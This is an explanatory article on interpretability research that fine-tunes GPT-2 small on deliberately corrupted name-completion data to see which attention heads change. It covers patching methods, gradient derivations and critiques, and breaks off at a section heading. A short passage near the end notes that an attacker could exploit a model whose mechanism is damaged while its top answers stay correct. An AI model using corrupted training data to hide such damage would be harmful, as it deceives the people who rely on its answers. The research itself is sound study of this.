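# Using deliberately corrupted training data to find which components a language model relies on

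## The name-completion task, its attention heads and how they are measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer trained neural networks. For a handful of simple tasks, researchers have identified which parts of a language model carry out the task. Deliberately corrupted training data offers a way to test these findings. Researchers alter a task's training data so that it contradicts one step of the known mechanism, train the model further on the altered data, and compare the model before and after to see which parts changed. If the findings are right, the components that carry out the contradicted step should change most.

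Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, ran the central experiments on GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019. They made three corrupted versions of a name-completion task and one of a year-comparison task. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. It is tiny by current standards, and the evidence on this method comes from small models like it.

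### Corrupted prompts and corrupted training sets

In this field, "corrupted" also has an older use, which refers to prompts rather than training data. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists ways to corrupt the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" removes the repetition the task depends on, while replacing it with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. A researcher runs the model on the original and altered prompts, then compares the internal values or copies some of them from one run into the other. This doesn't change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

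Researchers corrupt the training data by altering one element in each of thousands of sentences. Training the model on these sentences adjusts its weights to make the altered text more probable. Researchers can then compare the model before and after this training.

Prompting the model with the sentence containing Alice shows which of its existing components respond to a repeated name. Training the model on the same kind of sentence shows how the optimiser adapts it to text without a repeated name, which depends on both the circuit and which adjustments lower the training loss. A head that is essential to the task can therefore be easy to detect with a corrupted prompt but hardly change during corrupted training.

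### Tokens, logits and the two halves of a head

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because later layers read from it what earlier layers added and it does no processing itself. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities.

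Each layer contains attention heads followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Only the attention heads move information from one position to another. A head does this in two steps, which Elhage and colleagues showed to be separable. One half of the head, the QK half, decides where it attends: it computes a query at the current position and a key at every available position, and the match between query and key sets how much attention each position gets. The other half, OV, determines what the head takes from those positions and what it writes at the current one. In symbols, the output of a head at position *i* is

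*h_i* = Σ_j *A_ij* · *W_OV* · *x_j*

where *x_j* is the residual stream at position *j*, *A_ij* is the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j* (the shares add up to 1), and *W_OV* is a fixed matrix of weights. The full table of shares *A* is the head's attention pattern.

Training can change which name a head attends to or how the head affects that name's logit. A head that copies names might keep copying them but attend to the wrong one. Or it might attend to the same name as before but lower that name's logit instead of raising it. Both changes can lead the model to give the same answers.

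### One sentence through the circuit

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO). John is the subject, and the two mentions of his name are labelled S1 and S2. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates, with the two names in either order. They used only names, places and objects that are single tokens, so that positions line up across sentences. GPT-2 small ranked the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

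A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one left over. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that does roughly this, and sorted those heads into seven classes. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero, and END is the last token of the prompt, "to".

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
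|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" (the token after S1) | S1 | Copies information about "John" one position on |
| Duplicate Token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | S2 | S1 | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | S2 | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | END | S2 | Steers Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
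| Name Mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | END | IO | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative Name Mover | L10H7, L11H10 | END | IO | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup Name Mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | END | Varies | Replaces Name Mover Heads when they are disabled |

The circuit's computation starts at the second "John", where Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction Heads produce the same information indirectly. An induction head normally finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes whatever followed it. Here, a Previous Token Head copies information about the first "John" to the next position, "went", and the Induction Heads use that information to find "went". Their output then serves as a pointer to the first "John" (S1) rather than making "went" more likely as the next word, which would not help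 with this task. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the pointer is built. Three of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads (L0H10, L5H8 and L5H9) also have less clear attention patterns than the rest.

At the final "to", the S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John", with an average attention share of 0.51. From there they pass two signals to the queries of the Name Mover Heads, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first mention. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by swapping in S-Inhibition outputs from sentences where one signal was intact and the other reversed or scrambled. Position had more than twice the effect of identity. With both signals reversed, the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary" before.

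The Name Mover Heads, steered away from "John", attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the logit for "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through only the OV half of each head. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Negative Name Mover Heads attend to the same name and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss in training when it is wrong. Later researchers have classed them as copy suppressors. Wang and colleagues discovered the Backup Name Mover Heads by accident, when they disabled all three Name Mover Heads and the model's margin for "Mary" fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Four of the eight heads they labelled as backups behave much like ordinary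 Name Mover Heads, and the other four are a mixed group.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict when the model would fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the subject 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning John again in the same place did not reduce accuracy, so the added sentence alone did not cause the errors.

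The account covers only attention heads. Disabling any single MLP after the first left the model's performance on the task mostly intact, but disabling all of them together made the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

### Logit difference and direct logit attribution

The standard metric for this task is the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a logit of 15 and "John" a logit of 12. The difference is 3, and since softmax exponentiates the logits, "Mary" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "John", regardless of the other tokens' logits. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 on the task.

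Logit difference suits the study of heads because the residual stream is a sum, so each head's contribution can be considered separately. If one head adds 1.5 to the logit of "Mary" and 0.3 to that of "John", it contributes 1.2 of the 3-point difference. A Negative Name Mover Head might contribute −0.8. Direct logit attribution estimates these contributions by projecting a head's output vector onto the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John". The estimates are approximate because the model rescales the residual stream just before the final step. Wang and colleagues plotted this projection against each Name Mover Head's attention to a name and found a correlation above 0.81. Chhabra and colleagues draw the same plot for a head before and after corrupted training. A shift along the attention axis suggests a change in the head's QK half, while a change in the projection for a given amount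 of attention suggests a change in its OV half.

A logit difference can mislead when used alone. If "Mary" has a logit of 15 and "John" has 12, the difference falls from 3 to 0 whether "Mary" drops to 12 or "John" climbs to 15. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric more than others but still advise looking at the separate logits, because any kind of damage to a model can lower the wrong answer's logit and so appear to help. Corrupted training can also teach a model to answer with some third name. If that name had a logit of 20 while "Mary" stayed at 15 and "John" at 12, the logit difference would still be 3, but the model would answer with the third name instead of "Mary".

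### Ablation and patching

Direct attribution also misses heads that act through other heads. The S-Inhibition Heads affect the output mainly by changing where the Name Mover Heads attend, so direct attribution leaves out most of their influence. To find it, researchers have to interfere with the model while it runs.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest method sets the component's output to zero, but later components may depend on its usual level, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set. Their reference sentences came from the same templates and contained three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammar and the fact that a name belongs at that point, but not which name was repeated. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have removed too little, because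 they all contain a repeated name, and the average would preserve that information.

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from another run, usually on a corrupted prompt. Copying corrupted values into a clean run tests whether the model needed the original values, while copying clean values into a corrupted run tests whether those values are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one changes little because the other still works, but restoring either one brings the behaviour back. Name Mover Heads and their backups come close to this arrangement, so a test that disables one head at a time will underestimate these heads' importance.

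Patching a head normally changes everything downstream of it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace most of the circuit, limits the change to a chosen route. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. They then gave one head its output from the second run, held every other head at its value from the first, and recorded the resulting input to a chosen receiver. In a final run, they gave the receiver that input and let everything after it respond normally. When the receiver was the logits, patching L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching L10H7 or L11H10 greatly increased it. When the receiver was the Name Mover Heads' queries, patching the four S-Inhibition Heads had the most noticeable effect.

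Results from all these methods depend on how they are applied. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied models of up to 6 billion parameters and found that the choice of metric and corruption method can change conclusions about which components matter.

### When a circuit counts as an explanation

Wang and colleagues define three tests for a proposed circuit. *F*(*M*) is the average logit difference of the whole model, and *F*(*C*) is the average logit difference of the circuit when every head outside it is mean-ablated.

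A circuit is faithful if the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small. For the 26 heads, the gap was 0.46 and the full model's score was 3.56, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it and the model perform similarly after the same heads are removed from both. For every set *K* of heads in the circuit, |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small. A circuit that leaves out backup heads fails this test, because removing the Name Mover Heads from both hurts the circuit's performance far more than the model's. The 26-head circuit passed when Wang and colleagues chose *K* at random or removed a whole class of heads at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference, so the circuit is missing something the model uses.

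A circuit is minimal if every head in it contributes to its performance. For each head *v*, there should be some set *K* of other heads in the circuit such that removing *v* after *K* changes the score substantially, meaning that |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large. With all four S-Inhibition Heads ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24. Keeping only L8H10 of these four raised it to 1.01, while keeping only L7H3 raised it to 0.43. Heads with the same label can differ considerably in their effect, and some heads in the circuit barely passed the threshold of 1% of the original score.

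The 87% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on details of the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the same circuit again with small changes of method in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores also varied widely from sentence to sentence, so the circuit can match the full model poorly on many sentences even when the average score is good.

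In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied the rare prompts on which GPT-2 small picks the wrong name. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right and 15.2% of those it got wrong. On the latter, the circuit usually gave the correct name. Restoring omitted heads at selected positions, 63 additions in all, raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% in a separate test set, while lowering agreement on correct answers by less than half a percentage point.

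The 26 heads in the published circuit explain the model's correct answers well but its wrong answers poorly, and corrupted training aims to produce wrong answers. A study that looks for changes only in those heads could therefore miss part of what training did. To show that training mainly altered the circuit, a study also needs to check the other 118 heads.

### Comparing a model before and after training

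Ordinary activation patching compares two inputs in one model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model patching, which compares two models that differ by some training. Both models receive the same input, and a component's value in one model replaces the same component's value in the other. Any change in the answer then comes from the difference between the models.

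One study tested how fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, affects a task called entity tracking. The model reads "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on through seven boxes, then should complete "Box F contains the" with "apple". The base model, Llama-7B, has about 7 billion parameters and got 66% of the questions right. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, got 82%, although neither was trained on this task.

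Prakash and colleagues first found a circuit of 72 heads in the base model, Llama-7B, that matched the model's full accuracy. Run alone in the fine-tuned models, the same heads recovered 89% of Goat-7B's accuracy and 88% of FLoat-7B's. The heads also kept their roles. New circuits traced in these two arithmetic models were larger, at 175 heads, and roughly contained the original one. They then used cross-model patching to find the source of the fine-tuned models' higher accuracy. When they copied the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to match theirs. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass along the object's position gave a smaller but substantial gain. They concluded, based on one task and three fine-tuned models, that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism rather than built a new one.

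That result is the starting point for corrupted training, because if helpful training strengthens the heads that already do a task, training that contradicts the task may weaken or redirect those same heads. The result also shows that values from a fine-tuned model can still work inside the original model, even though fine-tuning could have changed how the model encodes information.

Cross-model patching does not by itself show which weights changed, because a head's output depends on earlier layers as well as its own weights. If training alters only the S-Inhibition Heads, the Name Mover Heads will still attend to different names and produce different outputs. Patching those outputs from one model into the other will make the Name Mover Heads look altered, even though their own weights have not changed.

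The result also depends on which part of the head the researcher patches. Let a prime mark values from the newly trained model. Patching the attention pattern gives the original model Σ_j *A′_ij* · *W_OV* · *x_j*, so the head attends where the trained model's head attends but keeps its original OV weights and inputs. Patching the output gives Σ_j *A′_ij* · *W′_OV* · *x′_j*, which combines the new pattern, the new OV weights and any upstream changes. Chhabra and colleagues used both methods, and the results differed for one head, L8H11. In a model trained to answer with the repeated name, patching this head's pattern into the original model lowered performance on the task, while patching its output raised it. They attributed the first effect to the QK half of the head and the second to the OV half. The first attribution is reasonable, though the pattern also reflects changes in earlier heads.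 The test doesn't establish the second, because the patched output also includes the new pattern. To isolate OV, they would have had to keep the original pattern and inputs and swap in only the new *W_OV*.

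## Building the corrupted training sets, and the clean-data control

Chhabra and colleagues corrupted their training data by changing one name in each sentence. They did this in the first version of their experiments, presented at a 2024 workshop of ICML (a machine learning conference), and in a longer version published in the 2025 Findings of NAACL (a computational linguistics conference).

### One sentence, three edits

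Their clean example is "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to Rebecca". Mark is the subject, and Rebecca is the indirect object and the right answer.

| Dataset | Second clause after the edit | Heads the edit targets |
|---|---|---|
| Name moving | "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" | Name Mover Heads (main text) or S-Inhibition Heads (appendix) |
| Subject duplication | "Mark gave flowers to Mark" | S-Inhibition Heads and their interaction with Name Mover Heads |
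| Duplication | "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca" | Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads |

In the name-moving data, a random name, such as "Stephanie", replaces the answer. Name Mover Heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence, and the random name doesn't appear there, so copying always gives the wrong answer. In the subject-duplication data, the answer is the name that S-Inhibition Heads normally steer the model away from. In the duplication data, a random name replaces the second "Mark", so there is no repeated name to detect. In the workshop version, Chhabra and colleagues also listed S-Inhibition Heads as a target of this edit.

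The published paper's main text describes name moving as a way to disrupt copying by Name Mover Heads, while an appendix describes it as a way to observe S-Inhibition Heads. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of the circuit, because a change in either class of heads would match a stated target.

### Training set-up

The clean dataset and the three corrupted ones each contain 6,360 sentences, built from the original 15 templates, 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects. Chhabra and colleagues chose this size because they expected a much larger dataset to make changes in the model harder to detect, and a much smaller one to cause overfitting.

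Every fine-tuning run used a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight decay of 0.1 and the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each weight. Each batch had 10 sentences, so one epoch, or pass through the data, is 636 updates. Most of the detailed comparisons use models trained for 3 or 5 epochs, and the longest clean run lasted 100 epochs. All the fine-tuning took 11 GPU hours. The paper gives GPT-2 small's size as 80 million parameters, but the released model has 124 million, as *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports.

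Chhabra and colleagues call the training unsupervised, meaning that the model learns to predict the next token of plain text. They don't specify which tokens count towards the loss. If all of them do, as is usual, the final name is only one of about 13 predictions in the example sentence, and the model also learns the wording of the templates. Heads that play no part in choosing the name may then change too. Training on clean data controls for this because the clean sentences share the same templates.

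### How the training loss reaches a head

Chhabra and colleagues chose their edits by reasoning about the circuit, without calculating how each one would affect the heads. The predictions below are rough inferences from the standard formula for the gradient, not findings from their paper.

At each position, the loss is the cross-entropy *L* = −log *p_y*, where *p_y* is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If *z_v* is the logit of token *v*, then log *p_v* = *z_v* − log Σ_u exp(*z_u*). Differentiating, as *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) does step by step, gives

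∂*L*/∂*z_v* = *p_v* − *y_v*

where *y_v* is 1 for the actual next token and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so it pushes each logit by *y_v* − *p_v*. The answer's logit goes up, and every other logit goes down in proportion to its token's probability.

Some numbers show how much the choice of answer matters. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the indirect object an average probability of 49%. With a logit difference of 3.56, the subject would get about 1.4%. Suppose that "Stephanie" gets 0.1%. The pushes on the logits are then:

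| Final name in training | "Rebecca" | "Mark" | "Stephanie" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebecca (clean) | +0.51 | −0.014 | −0.001 | +0.524 |
| Stephanie (name moving) | −0.49 | −0.014 | +0.999 | −0.476 |
| Mark (subject duplication) | −0.49 | +0.986 | −0.001 | −1.476 |

Subject duplication lowers the logit difference almost three times as much as clean training raises it. The original model already assigns about half the probability to "Rebecca" but almost none to "Mark".

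The gradient then passes back through the unembedding matrix, which makes the gradient on the final residual stream *g* = Σ_v (*p_v* − *y_v*) *u_v*, where *u_v* is the unembedding vector of token *v*. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives the same expression for the direct path from a head to the logits, and shows that its main term is the answer's unembedding vector multiplied by −(1 − *p_y*). Because the residual stream is a sum, every head's output at the final position receives the same *g* along this path, whether or not the head has anything to do with names, but this gradient changes each head's weights differently.

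The update to a head's OV weights is proportional to −*g* times the input the head attends to. A Name Mover Head attends to "Rebecca" in one sentence and another name in the next. In the name-moving and subject-duplication data, each update reduces the head's tendency to raise the logit of the name it attends to, so together the updates weaken copying in general. A head that always attends to the first word of the sentence gets much the same input regardless of the names, and its updates for different names largely cancel.

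Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derived the corresponding rule for where a head attends. Let *s_j* be the head's attention score for position *j* before the softmax, and *A_j* the resulting attention share. Then

∂*L*/∂*s_j* = *A_j* (*b_j* − Σ_k *A_k b_k*), with *b_j* = *g* · *W_OV* *x_j*

The quantity *b_j* measures how much the loss would rise if the head attended more to position *j*. Training moves attention away from positions where *b_j* is above the head's average and towards positions where it is below that average.

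For example, a head might add 3 to a name's logit if it gave that name all its attention. Suppose it gives 0.6 of its attention to "Rebecca", 0.1 to the two mentions of "Mark" combined, and 0.3 to words that don't affect either logit. In the subject-duplication data, *b* is 3 × 0.49 = 1.47 for "Rebecca" and 3 × −0.986 = −2.96 for "Mark", and the head's average is 0.59. The gradient on the attention score is 0.6 × (1.47 − 0.59) = 0.53 for "Rebecca" and 0.1 × (−2.96 − 0.59) = −0.35 for "Mark", so gradient descent shifts attention from "Rebecca" to "Mark". In the name-moving data, the gradient for "Rebecca" is 0.35, but copying "Mark" doesn't help either, so most of the attention moves to the other words.

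Name Mover Heads should therefore change under any dataset that changes the final name, no matter which step of the circuit the researchers wanted to contradict. S-Inhibition Heads act mainly through the Name Mover Heads' queries, so most of the gradient relevant to their role reaches them through those heads. Duplicate Token and Induction Heads are one step earlier in the circuit.

This calculation covers only the first update and the direct path. Adam also rescales the gradient for each weight, so tripling a gradient doesn't triple the resulting change. The prediction is wrong for Negative Name Mover Heads. These heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, so the formula predicts that they will attend more to "Rebecca" on subject-duplication data. In the experiment, they ended up suppressing "Mark".

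### Changing the answer or changing the cue

The name-moving and subject-duplication edits change only the answer after the final "to" in the training text. The original model therefore computes the same internal values for the prompt as it does on clean data.

The two datasets still differ in how useful those values are. In the subject-duplication data, the repeated name is always the answer, so finding it is as useful as before, and the model could keep its detection heads and change only the last step. In the name-moving data, nothing in the sentence predicts the answer. If the random names are drawn evenly from a list of 100, each is correct 1% of the time, and the average push on a name's logit is 0.01 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that name. The push reaches zero for every name when each has a probability of about 1%, so unless the model memorises individual sentences,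 it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the names.

The duplication edit removes the cue and keeps the answer, "Rebecca", in the first clause, so copying still works. But with "Tim" giving the flowers, there is no way to tell whether Mark or Rebecca receives them. Suppose the model gives each name a probability of 0.25. When the answer is "Rebecca", the pushes are +0.75 for "Rebecca" and −0.25 for "Mark", and when it is "Mark" they are reversed. If the two cases are equally common, each name gets an average push of +0.25, which favours copying a name from the first clause without favouring either one.

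This data also contains no repeated names for Duplicate Token and Induction Heads to detect. Detecting repeats never leads to a wrong answer during training, so the loss would put little pressure on these heads to stop doing it. Chhabra and colleagues found no significant change after this training, which is expected whether or not the model relies on these heads. Training against repeat detection would require sentences where a name repeats but the repetition doesn't predict the answer, for example because the repeated name is correct in half of them.

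If the loss covers every token, the duplication data does change one target token. After the comma, the model has to predict "Tim", whereas clean sentences always have a name from the first clause there. Training on this target would discourage copying at that position, but the logit difference measures only the choice of name at the end of the sentence.

### Training on clean data

GPT-2 small already preferred the right name in almost every example, so clean training had few errors to correct. It mainly widened the margin, raising the average logit difference from about 3.56 to 6.32 after one epoch and 26.83 after 100.

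Chhabra and colleagues searched for a new circuit at each stage and ran the original circuit alone in the fine-tuned model. They took the difference between the two scores as the contribution of the added heads. The last column of the table gives this difference as a share of the new circuit's score.

| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Contribution of added heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
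| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 | 19% |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 | 19% |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 | 10% |
| 15 | 16.77 | 16.73 | 0.91 | 5% |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 | 2% |
| 50 | 22.87 | 22.75 | 0.35 | 2% |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 | 2% |

The first epoch added 2.76 to the logit difference, while each of the last 50 added about 0.08. A slowdown is expected, because the cross-entropy gradient on the right answer's logit has size 1 − *p_y*, where *p_y* is the probability the model gives that answer. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this forces the gradient towards zero as the model becomes confident. The later figures may also partly reflect memorisation, since Chhabra and colleagues average the score over sentences from the fine-tuning dataset.

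They call the effect circuit amplification and trace it to three changes. Most of the amplification came from the original heads becoming stronger. L9H9, a Name Mover Head, gave much less attention to the subject's name after training and wrote more strongly in favour of the indirect object. Disabling each class of the original heads also changed the logit difference much more in the fine-tuned model than in GPT-2 small. But that comparison uses absolute changes. After 3 epochs the total logit difference is more than three times its original size, so a class that only kept its share of the total would also appear more than three times as important.

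Training also added heads to the circuit that did the same jobs as existing ones. By the paper's measure of size, the circuit grew by about 40% between epochs 1 and 100, but the contribution of the added heads fell to 0.41 out of 26.65. This contribution is the absolute change in the score without the added heads, so it doesn't show whether they raised or lowered the score. It could also understate what they do if the original heads compensate for their absence.

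Some Backup Name Mover Heads also began to work as Name Mover Heads even when no other head was disabled. After 3 epochs, the direct contribution of L10H10 rose from 0.4 to 1.8, an increase equal to about a sixth of the model's total gain. In the workshop version, Chhabra and colleagues add that disabling L10H10 after training caused other heads to compensate, as happens with ordinary Name Mover Heads. Wang and colleagues had already listed L10H10 among the four backups that behave much like Name Mover Heads, so training may have strengthened it more than it changed its function. L10H10 was also part of the original circuit, so its growth doesn't count towards the added heads in the table.

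So even training on data that agrees with the task changes the circuit's heads substantially. The fairest comparison for a corrupted model is a model trained on clean data for the same number of epochs, but Chhabra and colleagues mostly compare corrupted models with the original GPT-2 small.

### Why the Negative Name Mover Heads grew too

Training on clean data also strengthened the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the right answer. Chhabra and colleagues found this counterintuitive, particularly because the strengthening continued in the longer runs. They suggested that these heads matter to the task in some less direct way.

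McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) offer a simpler explanation in *Copy Suppression*. They studied one of these heads, L10H7, on ordinary text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to its earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. In "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict a second "love", and the head suppresses it, making "war" more likely. This behaviour accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. On the name-completion task, the output of the negative heads depended entirely on the Name Mover Heads.

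If clean training makes Name Mover Heads predict "Rebecca" more strongly, the negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, have a stronger prediction to suppress. Their output would then grow even if their weights stayed the same. Putting their original weights into the fine-tuned model would test this, but Chhabra and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

They do report growth in self-repair, the tendency of other components to compensate when a researcher disables one. They estimate it from

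change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair

If a head contributes 3 to the logit difference and disabling it lowers the difference by only 1, self-repair is 2. For L9H9, self-repair rose roughly in line with training time and then shifted abruptly. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that this happened because of dropout (randomly disabling parts of the model during training) and a growing number of backup heads.

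Stronger negative heads could produce some of the same effect. When McDougall and colleagues disabled the three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, the negative heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Self-repair would also grow in absolute terms if other components kept compensating for the same fraction of a larger direct effect. Rushing and Nanda, who developed the measure, warn in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that self-repair is noisy and that some of it comes from the normalisation step before the logits rather than from any backup head.

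### Fine-tuning on other text

Chhabra and colleagues measured four more versions of GPT-2 to see whether amplification depends on training for the task itself. They trained one themselves for a single epoch on their clean dataset mixed with about 213,000 samples from TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. The other three were publicly available.

| Fine-tuning data | Logit difference | Circuit alone |
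|---|---|---|
| TinyStories and the clean dataset | 13.51 | 13.19 |
| Dolly (instructions and answers) | 5.39 | 5.28 |
| Mathematics papers | 4.50 | 4.36 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 3.46 | 3.46 |

The results only partly support Chhabra and colleagues' conclusion that amplification extends to general datasets. The largest gain came from the one mixture that included the task. Its score was more than twice the 6.32 from one epoch on the clean dataset alone. This suggests that the stories helped, but the mixture also involved about 34 times as many updates. The Dolly and mathematics models gained modestly, and the WikiText model scored slightly below the original 3.56. Prakash and colleagues also found mixed results on entity tracking, where fine-tuning on user conversations raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, far less than fine-tuning on arithmetic did.

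Amplification may also depend on the model already being good at the task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made this objection to the name-completion experiments and chose five mathematical tasks on which the original models did poorly. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters and compared the circuits at successive stages. The circuits kept most of their components, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did.

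Corrupted training resembles those mathematical tasks in that GPT-2 small almost never answers "Mark" or "Stephanie" at the start. If corrupted training also works mainly by rewiring connections, a list of the heads that remain in the circuit will miss much of the change.

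## The name-moving corruption, with random names as answers

Chhabra and colleagues built the name-moving data, in which a random name replaces the right answer, to see how the copying heads adapt.

### What an ideal learner would do

If each answer is drawn uniformly at random from the 100 first names in the dataset, the best prediction gives each name a probability of 1/100. The loss on the final name is then −ln(1/100) = ln 100, or about 4.61. No model can average a lower loss than this on new sentences, so a clearly lower loss on the training sentences would be a sign of memorisation.

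Copying makes the loss worse. If a model keeps giving the indirect object 49%, GPT-2 small's average, and spreads the other 51% evenly over the remaining 99 names, its average loss is

−0.01 · ln 0.49 − 0.99 · ln(0.51/99) ≈ 5.22

Giving up copying would therefore lower the loss by about 0.62. Nearly all of that reduction comes before the preference for the indirect object is gone. A model that makes the indirect object only 1.5 times as probable as each other name is already within 0.001 of the best possible loss, so training puts very little pressure on the model to remove what remains of the preference.

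The flat spread is ideal only if the two names in the sentence are as likely as any others to be the answer. Chhabra and colleagues write that the model has to output a name "not present in the input", which may mean that they excluded both. In that case the sentence would carry a little information about the answer, and the ideal learner would give those two names no probability and each of the others 1/98. Its loss would be ln 98, or 4.58, slightly lower than the loss from a flat spread.

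### The answers after three epochs

After 3 epochs of this training, Chhabra and colleagues gave the model the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave milk to". The five tokens with the highest logits were all names:

| Name | Logit | How many times as probable Mary is |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 21.70 | |
| Elizabeth | 21.40 | 1.35 |
| Melissa | 21.34 | 1.43 |
| Christine | 21.24 | 1.58 |
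| Stephanie | 21.08 | 1.86 |

After training, the model still gives the right answer, but Mary is only 1.35 times as probable as Elizabeth. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for a software library used to study such models, runs the original GPT-2 small on almost the same prompt, with "a bottle of milk" in place of "milk". There, Mary gets 70% and John 4.5%. Elizabeth isn't among the ten most likely tokens, so its probability is below 0.42%, and Mary is more than 160 times as probable.

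Only the gaps between logits can be compared across the two models, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit for "Mary" is 21.70, higher than the 18.09 in the tutorial, but its probability must have fallen. Based on the five logits in the table, that probability is at most 28%, and it is about 2% if the rest of the 100 names have logits just below Stephanie's.

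Mary's small lead is weak evidence that the model still identifies the indirect object. GPT-2 small prefers some names to others regardless of the sentence. According to TransformerLens, a single bias term raises John's logit by 1 relative to Mary's, which is more than the spread of 0.62 in the table. A fair test would average over many prompts and let each name appear in both roles. All five names are women's names, which is also odd. This could be chance, or the model could still be using something about Mary or John to choose names.

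Chhabra and colleagues report a slight general bias towards the indirect object, but they give figures only for this prompt. They don't report the average logit difference, the standard measure of the task, for this corruption, so we don't know how far it fell. John isn't in the table, so its logit can be at most 21.08. That puts the logit difference for this prompt at 0.62 or more, compared with 2.74 for the original model on the tutorial's prompt.

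With longer training, the ability to pick out the indirect object disappears completely, though Chhabra and colleagues don't say after how many epochs. In the published version, they add that the remaining bias is "non-negligible", which contradicts the rest of the sentence and is probably a slip for "negligible".

They suggest that an attacker might exploit the earlier stage, when a model gives correct answers despite a damaged mechanism. Checking only the model's top answer would miss the damage, but it would be easy to detect from the probabilities, because the model now rates many names as nearly as likely as the right one.

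### The heads that stopped copying

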